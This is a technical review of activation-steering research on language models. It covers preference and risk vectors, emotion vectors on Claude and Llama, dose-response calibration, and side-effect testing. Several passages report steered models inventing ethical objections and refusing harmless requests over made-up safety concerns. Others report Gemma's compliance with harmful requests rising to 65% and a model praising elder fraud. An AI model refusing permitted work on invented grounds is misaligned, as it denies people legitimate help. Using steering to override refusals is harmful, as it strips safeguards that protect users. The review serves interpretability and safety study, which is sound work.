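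The researchers built two other vectors for comparison. The first was the average difference between activations for words such as "danger" and "gamble" and those for words such as "safety" and "guarantee". The second came from running the same regression with certainty equivalents in place of the map. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money that someone values as highly as the gamble, and the researchers estimated it by asking the model for the most it would pay to play.

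The test used four choices from classic research on human decisions. One offered an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000, and another offered a 5% chance of $100 or a sure $5. The other two replaced the gains with losses of the same size. People tend to gamble when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and to take the sure option in the other two cases.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect with a score they call steerability:

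steerability = average over the four choices of (p₊ − p₋)

Here p₊ is the probability of choosing the risky option with the vector added at a multiplier of 900, and p₋ is the probability with the vector subtracted at the same strength. A score of 0 means no average effect and 1 means complete control. For example, if p₊ is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and p₋ is 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, the differences are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and the steerability is their average, 0.5.

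The score averages differences in probability, so a move from 40% to 60% counts the same as one from 79% to 99%, although the second is about four times as large in log-odds.

The study plots its steerability values without stating the numbers. The word-based vector had little effect on the four choices. The vectors from certainty equivalents and from the Markov chain both made the model take more risks when added and fewer when subtracted. The word-based vector is a fairly weak test of contrasting prompts in general, because the words came from a list and had nothing to do with choosing between gambles. A vector made by contrasting answers to real gambles would have been a stronger comparison.

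The effect extended beyond gambles. The model rated the riskiness of 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping and cheating on an exam, from 1 to 7. The Markov-chain vector shifted these ratings more than either alternative, in both directions. The word-based vector worked better than the certainty-equivalent vector when they were subtracted, and in the smaller Gemma-2-2B it worked better in both directions. These results don't fully support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that both choice-based vectors consistently beat the word-based one.

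The Markov-chain method carried over from choices to ratings, but with a different edit. Each layer has its own vector, and the method worked best at layer 39 for choices and at layer 8 for ratings. The ratings therefore don't show that a single edit changes both choices and perceptions of risk.

The researchers tested free text by steering the final layer while the model completed sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam". When they steered towards risk, the model played down the offence more often, for example by calling the theft of a cable connection slightly more minor than other thefts. When they steered towards caution, it used more words of moral disapproval. The evidence consists of word clouds and selected examples, and in one example the model called cheating a very bad idea despite being steered towards risk.

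It is also unclear whether the vector encodes an attitude to risk. Both cautious and bold players would prefer a 90% chance of $100 to a 10% chance, so much of the preference map must reflect a gamble's average payoff. Adding the vector may simply make gambles more attractive to the model. Offering it two gambles with the same average payoff but different variance would help to separate the explanations. Greater tolerance of risk should favour the gamble with the higher variance, whereas a general liking for gambles should make both more attractive.

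### Raising one task and lowering the other

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B with the preference vector while it chose between two tasks. Adding the vector to the whole prompt would tend to raise the model's valuation of both tasks, so they added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. In the running example, the tokens of the debugging task might get +c and those of the product description −c.

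At layer 23, the model chose the steered task about 1% of the time when c was −0.06 and about 99% of the time when c was +0.06, a shift of about 9.2 in log-odds. That figure is rough because log-odds change quickly near 0% and 100%. If the true rates were 2% and 98%, the shift would be 7.8. The effect was similar when one task was harmful and the other harmless, so steering can make the assistant choose a harmful task that it would normally avoid. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

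Steering only one of the two tasks produced about half the swing. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one of them could reliably make the model choose the other, but adding it gave only a small boost. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most harmless tasks so highly that there is little room to raise that value. Harmful tasks start with a low value, and in pairs that included one, adding and subtracting had roughly equal effects, which fits this explanation.

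Steering can also have little visible effect when the model is already almost certain of its choice. Gemma-2-2B always took the risky option in the four classic choices, so none of the vectors had a measurable effect on it. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem with word order in phrases such as "men and women". In Japanese and Chinese, the model was often almost certain of its preferred order, so steering made little visible difference. In such cases, the log-odds may have moved a long way while the probability barely changed. This can't explain the result for harmless tasks, because the choices started at 50% on average and could have moved in either direction.

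Steering part of a prompt can also change what the model objects to. In one prompt, a finance chief asks for help with an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Gilg and colleagues also wrote versions of such prompts that replaced the ethical problem with a routine detail. Without steering, the model never raised concerns about these versions. When they subtracted the vector from the activations on the routine detail, at a coefficient of 0.05, the model invented an ethical problem 49% of the time. The rate was 2% when they subtracted it on a neutral passage of similar length elsewhere in the prompt. The edit seems to change how the model evaluates the specific words it is applied to.

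Adding the vector to every token has much broader effects. With a coefficient of +0.05 at layer 25, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. At −0.05, it refused some harmless requests and cited made-up safety concerns. A developer who only wants to change which task a model picks should therefore edit the task tokens alone.

A reader of *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suggested that the vector might represent which part of the prompt the answer is likely to be about, rather than how much the model favours that part. Raising it on the debugging tokens would then make the model write about debugging without valuing it more. Gilg and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on how much a task stands out. The invented ethical problems count against this explanation, since making a passage less prominent should not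 lead the model to object to it.

Changing the valuation along this direction is therefore enough to change Gemma's choice, but removing the direction had almost no effect, so Gemma can choose without it.

### Why reading and steering favour different layers

The preference vector predicts utilities best at layer 32, but Gilg and colleagues found that steering works best at layer 23. They tested 20 layers at a coefficient of 0.05, each time adding the probe trained at that layer to the task tokens. The effect rose sharply at layer 17, remained strong up to layer 26, and collapsed after layer 35.

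The patching results suggest a reason. By layer 28, the token at the end of the user's turn already carries enough information to reverse the choice, so an edit to the task's own tokens probably comes too late to have much influence.

This probably explains why steering looked much weaker in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*. That experiment used the layer 31 probe on 300 pairs where the model chose task A between 20% and 80% of the time. A coefficient of 0.03 shifted the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points. Probabilities change fastest near 50%, so these pairs should have been easy to move, but a shift from 50% to 67% is only 0.7 in log-odds. Layer 31 is past the layers where editing task tokens later proved most effective.

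This explanation is an inference, since neither account of the project gives it, but another result in the earlier account supports it. When the model rated single tasks, steering the task tokens at this depth had no noticeable effect, while steering a token at the end of the prompt changed the ratings in two of three formats. By this depth, the value had apparently moved from the task tokens to later ones.

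Other differences may have contributed. The later experiment used coefficients twice as large, and the earlier set of 300 pairs included some where the model always chose whichever task came first. The model's choice rate for each task in such a pair is 50% when averaged over both orders, but steering has to overcome a strong position bias to change those choices.

Researchers who steer other models have also chosen layers somewhat before the middle. Im and Li used layer 13 of 32, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports layer 31 of 80 for its larger model. These layers and Gemma's layer 23 of 62 are all between 37% and 41% of the way through the network. In the risk study, however, steering worked best at layers 39 to 41, close to the output. The best layer depends on which tokens the researcher edits, and Zhu and colleagues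 added their vectors at every token, including the last, where a late edit can still change the scores of "A" and "B" directly.

### How strong to make the edit

Stronger edits have larger effects only up to a point. *Why Steering Works* (2026) gives a formula for the log-odds of a preferred answer at strength m, which in simplified notation is

log-odds = (w·h + a × m) × D(m) + b

The vector w is the direction the model uses for the preference, b is a constant, and a measures how closely the steering vector lines up with w. If the two vectors are at right angles, a is 0 and adding the steering vector doesn't help. D(m) falls as the edit pushes activations away from the values they have on ordinary text. Suppose w·h and a are both 1 and b is 0. If D is 0.9 at strength 2, the log-odds are 2.7. If D has fallen to 0.3 at strength 6, the log-odds are 2.1, so tripling the strength has weakened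 the effect.

Strong edits can also make the model's text incoherent. When Gilg and colleagues steered task tokens, another language model judged about 90% of the replies coherent at a coefficient of 0.10. When they steered every token in open-ended prompts, 11% of replies were incoherent at 0.07 and 97% at 0.10. A strength that is safe for one set of tokens may therefore be far too high for another. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* chooses the layer by giving equal weight to a vector's effect and the coherence of the resulting text.

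In the running example, the model chooses debugging 73% of the time, averaged over both orders. Suppose a developer subtracts the vector from the debugging tokens, adds it to those of the product description, and finds that the rate falls to 27%. The shift is

ln(0.27 / 0.73) − ln(0.73 / 0.27) = −1.0 − 1.0 = −2.0

The preference is now as strong as before but favours the product description. The change is large but much smaller than the 9.2 that Gilg and colleagues produced across their full range of coefficients.

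### Checks on a steering result

A fall from 73% to 27% is evidence of a changed preference only if other explanations fail, and a few checks rule out the most likely ones.

Researchers should repeat the test with random vectors of the same length, to check that the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model. In the Gemma experiments described earlier, random vectors changed choices by an average of −0.8 percentage points, compared with 17 for the preference vector. But this is a weak test. In a space of 5,376 dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given direction, so it typically moves the probe's reading only about one-seventieth as far as the preference vector does. A probe trained on shuffled utility scores would provide a harder test, because it comes from the same activations and procedure but contains no real preference. Zhu and colleagues compare three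 meaningful vectors but don't report a random one.

It is essential to test the options in both orders. Before any edit, the log-odds of choosing debugging were 2.2 when it came first and 0.2 when it came second. The table compares an edit that reverses the preference with one that only pushes the model towards the letter B. Each edit shifts the log-odds by 2.4.

| | Debugging is A | Debugging is B | Average |
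|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 90% | 55% | 73% |
| Edit to the preference | 45% | 10% | 27% |
| Push towards the letter B | 45% | 93% | 69% |

A researcher who tested only the first order would see the same fall, from 90% to 45%, in both cases. Averaging percentages slightly understates the shift, which is 2.4 in each order, not 2.0. Gilg and colleagues tested both orders. Zhu and colleagues don't report doing so, and the prompt they print for their four choices lists the risky gamble as option A. A push towards the letter A could therefore explain some of their effect on choices, especially because they edit activations so close to the output, but it couldn't explain the changes in ratings or text.

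Refusals need to be counted separately. Suppose under steering the model refuses in 40 of 100 runs, picks debugging in 54 and the product description in 6. Debugging then accounts for 90% of the completed choices but only 54% of all runs. Gilg and colleagues report rates among completed choices, but refusals stayed near their usual level, so they don't explain the steering effect.

Reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly can hide a similar problem. If an edit leaves "A" with 0.3% and "B" with 0.1%, rescaling them to add up to 100% gives "A" 75%, although the model would almost always write something else. The risk study rescaled its probabilities this way, so its choice results would be more convincing if it also reported the total probability of the two letters. Checking whether the written replies are coherent would reveal the same failure, as well as subtler damage, such as a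 model naming a task and then writing nonsense.

Finally, researchers should choose the vector, layer and strength on one set of options and test them on another. Zhu and colleagues picked the best layer using the same four gambles they used to report the effect, and this tends to exaggerate the effect. Gilg and colleagues chose layer 23 using 50 pairs of tasks and tested it on 150 pairs from the same pool, but two pairs appeared in both sets and 38 of the 150 included at least one task from the first set.

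They also extended the range of coefficients from 0.05 to 0.06 after seeing the results on the 150 pairs, so they describe that range as exploratory. This probably made little difference to the main finding. In a comparison with Qwen-3.5-122B, where steering failed at a coefficient of 0.05, they put Gemma's swing at 0.94, already close to the maximum of 1. The exact figures of 1% and 99% still need to be confirmed on a fresh set of tasks, with the layer and coefficients fixed in advance.

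## Predicting how far a given edit will move the preference

An edit is predictable if researchers can correctly forecast its effect before running it. They can forecast the effect's direction, its average size over many choices, or its size on a single choice. Each of these is harder than the one before, and most published successes concern direction and average size.

### Fitting the dose-response curve

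A dose-response curve shows how a choice changes with the steering coefficient, the dose. In the running example, the full edit took debugging from 73% to 27%, or from 1.0 to −1.0 in log-odds. If the effect is linear in log-odds, a fraction m of that dose gives

log-odds = 1.0 − 2.0 × m

Half the dose should therefore give log-odds of 0 and a rate of 50%.

Suppose the model still picks debugging in 70 of 100 runs at half the dose. A true rate of 50% would produce between about 40 and 60 picks 95% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. A rate of 70% is 0.85 in log-odds, so the first half of the dose moved the preference by only 0.15 and the second half by 1.85. The edit has something close to a threshold. A developer who extrapolated from the half dose would have expected a rate of 67% at full dose, where the actual rate is 27%.

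Many studies summarise the curve by the slope of its best-fitting straight line. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* fits this line to the average logit gap at seven strengths. The slope can fail to show a threshold. In the running example, with measurements at zero, half and full dose, the slope is −2.0 whether the half dose gives 50% or 70%.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a reason to expect a straight line in log-odds. They describe the model's behaviour with Bayes' rule, in which the log-odds of acting out a persona are the sum of a starting value and the evidence in the prompt. Steering changes the starting value in proportion to its strength m:

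log-odds = starting value + b × m + evidence from the prompt

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say something typical of, for example, a narcissist. The prompts contained up to 128 example answers that fit the persona. They fitted their formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the probabilities at strengths they had left out. The correlation between predictions and results averaged 0.98 across five personas.

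That forecast is excellent, but it was fairly easy to make. The fit and the test used the same vector and the same behaviour, so the formula only had to fill in missing points on a curve that the researchers had already partly measured.

A given change in log-odds moves the probability most near 50%, so small changes in dose matter most when the model is almost evenly split. At temperature 0, raising an option's log-odds from −0.5 to 0.5 takes the model from never choosing it to always choosing it.

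Saturation and loss of coherence limit the range of doses over which a linear fit is useful. When the effect saturates, the log-odds flatten as well as the probabilities. Once the model loses coherence, its reply may no longer reflect a choice between the tasks.

### Emotion vectors and Claude's choices

The most impressive forecast for a model's preferences comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), which studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave one vector per emotion. They also removed from these vectors the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text.

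The researchers then asked the model to choose between 64 activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They recorded whichever of "A" and "B" had the higher logit as its choice, and converted the results into Elo ratings. Openly admitting uncertainty had the highest rating, 2885, and giving instructions for a mass casualty attack had the lowest, 521. A day of writing and debugging Python code was rated 1589, and helping with creative writing was rated 1970. With that gap, the model would choose the Python work over creative writing about 10% of the time.

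Next, the researchers asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the activity's tokens activated each emotion vector. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo ratings at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. They used these correlations to predict the results of the steering experiment.

For that experiment, the researchers split the activities into two halves and steered one half by adding an emotion vector to its tokens, at a coefficient of 0.5 across the middle layers. They repeated this with 35 of the vectors. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, each vector's correlation with preference predicted its average steering effect (r = 0.85), accounting for 72% of the variation.

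The Elo changes amount to 1.2 in log-odds for "blissful" and −1.7 for "hostile". An activity that won half its comparisons against a rival would win about 77% of them under "blissful" and 15% under "hostile", if the rival's rating stayed the same. If the average effect held for debugging, "blissful" would raise its win rate against creative writing from 10% to 27%.

The true effect may be larger. The 64 published ratings average exactly 1500, as Elo ratings do when each option gains as many points as its opponent loses. If the ratings under steering work the same way, the unsteered half must have fallen by the same 212 points that the steered half rose. The gap between a steered activity and an unsteered one would then have grown by 424 points, enough for the steered activity to win 92% of the time if the two were evenly matched before.

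The experiment is good evidence that researchers can predict the direction and average size of the change in preference on this model. However, the 35 vectors covered emotions with both strongly positive and strongly negative correlations, and such a wide range tends to raise r. Much of the pattern may also be due to pleasant emotions raising the model's preference for an activity and unpleasant ones lowering it. Another language model rated how positive each emotion was, and these ratings correlated at 0.76 with how well the emotion's vector tracked preference. The figures 212 and −303 are averages over 32 activities, so they don't predict the change for any single activity.

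The edit may also have changed more than how much the model favoured an activity. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to describe some of the activities while they steered the same tokens. At a coefficient of 0.1, the model still declined to discuss defrauding elderly people. With "blissful" at 0.3, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity", so it still registered the activity but evaluated it differently. At 0.5, it no longer mentioned the fraud and instead offered to celebrate the joy of brightening someone's day.

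The preference experiment used that same coefficient of 0.5. Some of the rise in preference for harmful activities may therefore have happened because the model lost track of what they were, a risk of strong steering that Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge. Repeating the experiment at 0.3, and checking that the model can still name each activity, would help settle this. The preference vector controlled Gemma's choices at coefficients of 0.06 or less, so coefficients as large as 0.5 aren't always necessary.

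### The same experiment on Llama

Hong (2026), in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 205,200 stories and 64 activities. The correlational half of the result held up well. Activation of "hostile" correlated with the ratings at −0.71, almost the same as on Claude, and activation of "content", used in place of "blissful", correlated at 0.70.

Only three of the 35 steering vectors moved the average Elo score of the steered activities in the expected direction. The "content" vector lowered it by 4.6 points, and the "hostile" vector raised it by 0.7. The correlation between predictor and effect was −0.962.

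Hong takes the size of that correlation as confirmation that the vectors have a causal effect, and attributes the reversed sign to Llama's safety training. Hong argues that positive emotions made Llama favour helpful activities slightly more and reject aversive and harmful ones much more strongly, so the average fell. This explanation may be right, but the average effects are tiny. A loss of 4.6 points lowers an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to 49.3%. Hong attributes the small effects to Llama's weaker preferences, but Llama's ratings cover a range only three or four times narrower than Claude's, while the effect of the positive vector was 46 times smaller.

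The choice of layer is another possible cause. Hong edited layer 21 of 32, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Sofroniew and colleagues edited a range of middle layers and found that steering had a strong effect only there, although the vectors tracked preference about equally well at other depths. Editing Llama's middle layers would be a simple test.

An earlier, much smaller run on the same Llama model, with 30 emotions and 1,500 stories, gave a correlation of 0.868, and every tested effect had the expected sign. Even the direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on details of the method. A developer who predicted Llama's behaviour from the Claude result would have got the direction wrong for 32 of the 35 vectors in the later run.

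### Averages that hide reversed cases

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which Tan and colleagues steered Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat on multiple-choice questions about the models' behaviour and personality. They showed that an edit can work on average and still push a sizeable share of individual answers the wrong way. This happened partly because the models favoured particular answers, such as "A" or "Yes", even though the data used to build the steering vectors were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other.

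To measure this, the thesis takes the logit gap with steering minus the gap without it, for each question separately. The share of reversed cases is the proportion of questions for which that difference is negative. If the effects follow a bell curve, the share depends on the ratio of their mean to their standard deviation:

share reversed = Φ(−mean / standard deviation)

An edit's mean effect isn't enough to predict how often it will move the preference the wrong way. If effects are normally distributed with a mean of 2.0, this happens in about 2% of cases when the standard deviation is 1.0 and in about 31% when it is 4.0.

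### Forecasting which vectors will work

Testing every vector at a full set of doses takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for properties of the activations that predict success beforehand. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested whether the differences between the paired activations used to build a vector point in similar directions. If three pairs differ by (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), the mean difference is (1, 0), but only the first pair points that way, and the average cosine similarity with the mean is 0.33. For differences of (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), it is 0.93. Across 36 behaviours on Llama 2-7B-Chat, higher similarity went with larger average effects and fewer reversed cases. The link to reversed cases is more valuable, because most other predictors concern only the average effect.

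Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared several predictors on six models and 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio. It divides the squared length of the difference between the two group averages by the total variance within the groups:

ratio = ‖mean difference‖² / (variance in group 1 + variance in group 2)

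If the mean difference is (2, 0) and both entries have a variance of 1 in each group, the ratio is 4 / 4 = 1. Quadrupling the variances lowers it to 0.25. The researchers calculated the ratio on half of each dataset and measured the dose-response slope on the other half. In artificial data with a known true direction, the steering vector lay close to that direction when the ratio was high. This suggests why the ratio works on real models, although a correlation can't establish that better separation causes better steering.

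Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applies the model's output matrix to the activations at each layer and measures how often the correct next word scores highest. This readability score needs no training. For questions about continents, it peaked at about 0.7, and steering on Llama-8B raised the target word's probability by 0.77. For questions about odd and even numbers, the score stayed below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

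Across 24 concepts with closely matched questions, the score predicted steering success very well on five models. When Billa compared concepts whose questions differed in format and number of possible answers, the rank correlation fell to 0.18, a value that could be due to chance. A developer choosing among real behaviours is closer to this second case. The method also requires a correct next word, which a choice between two tasks doesn't have.

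Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found that readability isn't necessary for steering. The study tested 12 word tasks, such as giving antonyms, on six models. Each steering vector was the difference between activations on prompts with and without worked examples. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the correct answer could hardly ever be read out at any layer. The reverse, a readable answer that steering couldn't produce, occurred in only three. A more flexible decoder found the answer in five of the ten cases, but no method tried could find it in the other five.

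The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Billa's vectors push towards a particular answer, such as "Paris", while Nadaf's make the model carry out a task, and later layers compute the answer. Nadaf's vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, but answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. A preference vector on the task tokens is probably more like Nadaf's, since later layers still have to turn the valuation into a letter. If so, a low readability score would not be a reason to abandon the vector.

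Nadaf also checked whether the similarity between vectors from two wordings of a task predicts how well a vector from one wording works on the other. After accounting for the task, similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variation. The model's accuracy without any examples or steering was a cruder but better predictor, correlating with steering success at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model. Steering therefore seems to work mainly where the model can already do the task.

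In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the dose an SAE feature needs from the geometry of the SAE alone. They defined the dose as the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by ten percentage points. Features with many close neighbours tended to need a smaller dose, perhaps because adding such a feature also strengthens related ones. The relationship was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, weaker on Llama, and absent at the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B.

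The table gives the square of each correlation, which is the share of variation that the predictor accounts for. For studies that correlated ranks, this is the share of variation in the effects' ranks, not in their sizes.

| Predictor | What it forecasts | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with preference (Sofroniew and colleagues) | Average change in Elo | 0.85 | 72% |
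| Signal-to-noise ratio (Bhattarai and Alhanai) | Dose-response slope | 0.76 | 58% |
| Readability, matched concepts (Billa) | Largest change in probability | 0.86 to 0.91 (ranks) | 74% to 83% |
| Readability across layers, allowing for depth (Billa) | Change in probability | 0.51 | 26% |
| Close neighbours, best result (Khan and colleagues) | Dose needed | −0.55 (ranks) | 30% |

A predictor that explains 58% of the variation still leaves typical errors about 65% as large as those from always guessing the average. That is accurate enough to choose which of several vectors to try first, but not to set a dose. Khan and colleagues' predictors, for example, put features in roughly the right order but explained almost none of the variation in dose when tested on features left out of the fit. They attribute this partly to their coarse set of coefficients. Apart from the emotion vectors, all these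 predictors come from work on personas, facts, word tasks and refusals, and may do worse on choices between tasks.

### Several vectors at once

A developer may want to change more than one preference, for instance to make a model favour both debugging and short tasks. Adding up the vectors' separate effects in log-odds can give a wrong forecast, because vectors usually overlap. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of −0.5, adding both moves the activation by only 0.5 along each, half of what either would achieve alone. Even when vectors don't overlap, the combined edit is longer than each one alone, which makes incoherent replies more likely. Four perpendicular vectors of length 1, for example, add up to one of length 2.

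Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, measured the effects of steering vectors in practice. They studied users' preferences about writing style, not the model's own preferences, but the vectors work in the same way. The researchers built 36 vectors for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and tuned each vector's layer and strength separately. Another language model scored the text from 0 to 100 for the intended style and for coherence.

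Even single vectors varied a great deal in how well they worked. Vectors for a formal tone, bullet points and capitals for emphasis worked well on both models, while those for rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration worked poorly. Vectors tuned on short general questions often had less effect when the model wrote summaries or emails, although the vector for tweet style had more.

Adding two vectors lowered the style scores by 16 to 40 points compared with using each vector alone. The methods that preserved coherence didn't generally preserve style. On Qwen, averaging two vectors of equal length at layer 16 kept coherence at 97 but lowered style by 40 points. Removing the overlap between the vectors and adding both at full strength lowered style by 28.5 points and reduced coherence to 37. The best compromise on that model, equal-length vectors at layer 20, lowered style by 20 points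 and left coherence at 76. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the intended styles.

Smaller doses explain part of this loss. Averaging two vectors halves the strength of each, and averaging four leaves a quarter. In the equal-length methods, coherence rose as Subbiah and colleagues added vectors, which suggests that the doses had become too small. Dose can't explain all of the loss, because the methods that kept each vector at full strength also lost style. A dose that works for one vector therefore has to be measured again for every combination.

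### A calibration procedure

No general predictor can yet replace measuring each edit on the model being edited. The following procedure uses those measurements to make a forecast that can be proved wrong.

1. Split the tasks into a calibration set and a test set with no tasks in common. Use the calibration set to choose the vector, the layer and the tokens to edit, then leave them fixed.
2. Measure the choices without an edit. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* recommends no such test for preferences, but its rule for personality traits is a useful model.

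*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) calls a trait "natural" if it already scores at least 70 out of 100 and steering adds no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. Similarly, pairs in which the model is already almost certain can't move much further in the direction it favours, so they need a separate forecast. The experimenter runs at least five doses, including zero and both signs, with the tasks in both orders, then plots the log-odds against the dose and fits a line only over the range where the plot is straight and the replies stay coherent. Before running the edit on the test set, the experimenter writes down the predicted direction, the average shift with a margin of error, and the expected share of reversed cases. After the run, the experimenter reports the mean shift, its standard deviation, the share of reversed cases, and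 the proportion of refusals and incoherent replies.

Predictions of an edit's effect should include the cases where it fails. Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of the outputs at layer 20 as degenerate, for example because a token repeated more than 15 times in a row. That is reasonable when comparing features, but a developer's users would see those replies. In the same study, 46% of the features at layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B did not reach the target at any dose. The researchers recorded these features as needing more than the maximum dose, and leaving them out would have understated the typical dose.

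Suppose calibration forecasts a shift of −2.0 for the running example's edit, and ten new pairs of tasks then shift by −3.6, −3.1, −2.9, −2.6, −2.4, −2.2, −1.9, −1.5, −0.4 and +0.6. The mean is −2.0, which matches the forecast, but the standard deviation is 1.3 and one of the ten pairs moved the wrong way. A 95% range for the next pair runs from about −5 to +1. If the model chose the first task 73% of the time before the edit, it might choose it between 2% and 88% of the time afterwards.

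Ten pairs are also far too few to estimate the share of reversed cases. If one of the ten reverses, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses 500 test questions per behaviour, and with that many, an observed share of 10% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

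## Testing whether the changed preference holds across contexts and personas

Calibrating an edit shows a developer how it performs on choices like those in the calibration set. But a preference is a stable tendency, so a changed preference should also appear in other contexts. Suppose the edit makes a model favour writing a product description over debugging a program. Four tests check whether the edit changed more than the model's answers to one kind of question.

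- The edit should carry over to new settings. For example, the model should also favour the product description when it plans a day's work.
- It should leave unrelated preferences alone, such as how the model shares money.
- The steered choices should still fit one utility scale, so that scores fitted to some pairs of tasks predict the choices in other pairs.
- The effect should survive a change of persona, a long conversation or a move to another model.

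No published experiment seems to have put a single edit through all four tests, so the evidence comes from several vectors on several models.

### A generosity vector in other games

Zhang and colleagues carried out the most direct test of new settings. They built a steering vector from the SAE features that differ when Llama-3.1-8B is prompted to be "generous" or "selfish" in the Dictator Game. A strength of 1 adds the difference between the two prompts on those features, and a strength of −1 subtracts it. Under a neutral prompt, the model gave more as the strength rose from −3 to 3, with gifts moving towards zero at negative strengths and towards an equal split at positive ones.

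The researchers then used the same vector, without retuning it, in games with other rules. In the Trust Game, the model can send part of $100 to another player, who receives triple that amount and may return some of it. The model sent 16.4% on average without steering, 43.2% at a steering strength of 1 and 2.8% at −1. In the Public Goods Game, each of four players has $20, and every dollar a player contributes pays each of the four 50 cents. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $100, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Steering moved the answers in the expected direction in all of these games.

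The preference that carried over may be better described as a concern for fairness than as generosity. In the Ultimatum Game, the responder must state the lowest offer they would accept. A generous responder would accept a low offer, but positive steering raised the model's minimum.

Versions of the Dictator Game that multiply the gift could separate the two. If each dollar given becomes $4, the players end up equal when the model gives $20, since both then have $80. If each dollar becomes 25 cents, they end up equal when it gives $80. A vector for equal outcomes should move the gift towards those amounts, even if that means lowering it. Positive steering raised gifts in both versions. The increase with the fourfold multiplier would count against the fairness reading if the model already gave more than $20 before steering, but the study plots the gifts before steering without stating the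 amounts.

The vector may simply make the model name larger amounts. Steering hardly changed the answers to the three number puzzles mentioned earlier, but that is only weak evidence against this explanation. Steering that is strong enough to change the size of a gift may not change the answer to a puzzle when the model is nearly certain of the one correct answer.

In a harder control, the model would choose an amount of money that has no correct value and affects nobody else. Two of the study's other tasks work this way. In one, the model splits $100 between a safe asset and a risky one that is equally likely to double or become worthless. In the other, it chooses how much to receive today and how much to invest for a year at 10%. Zhang and colleagues applied the generosity vector in both tasks and plotted the answers, but they don't state whether the answers changed or by how much. These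 tasks therefore don't yet show whether the vector is specific to sharing.

A shift in the risk task could also have more than one explanation. Sending money in the Trust Game is partly a gamble, and the researchers included the risk and delay tasks because people's social preferences may correlate with their attitudes to risk and delay. Anyone testing for side effects has to decide beforehand which preferences should stay the same.

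### Side effects on other answers

An edit can change a model's answers on subjects it was not meant to affect. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models with emotion vectors while the models answered the German voter-advice questionnaire, which compares a person's policy views with those of the parties. On Mistral-7B, vectors for pleasant emotions pushed answers on individual policies to the left, and vectors for unpleasant emotions pushed them to the right. The ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions.

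A ranking can hide such changes. Suppose a model agrees with one party on 26 of 40 questions and with another on 18. If steering moves three answers from the first party's position to the second's, the totals become 23 and 21. The first party still ranks higher, so an auditor who recorded only the ranking would report no side effect.

Steering may also have had an undetected effect on two other models. Qwen-2.5-7B gave fixed answers to 89% of the questions and Gemma-2-9B to 95%, so steering may have moved the log-odds without changing any answers. Hollbeck and colleagues also built a vector for the contrast between judging actions by rules and judging them by their consequences. It shifted Mistral's answers on a test of moral reasoning but not on either of two political tests. An edit can therefore be fairly specific, but researchers have to check this for each vector.

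The preference vector has side effects too. Gilg and colleagues found that it changed Gemma's overall attitude towards its work on open-ended prompts. In their examples, the model rated its willingness 0 out of 10 when they subtracted the vector and 12 out of 10 when they added it. Adding the vector also led the model to assert preferences and turn away work it described as beneath it, so it didn't simply become more helpful. The vector affected how often the model refused requests and flagged ethical problems as well.

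Editing activations only on the words of the debugging task limits such effects, but may still influence later answers in the same conversation because the model can still attend to the altered activations.

### Whether steered choices fit one utility scale

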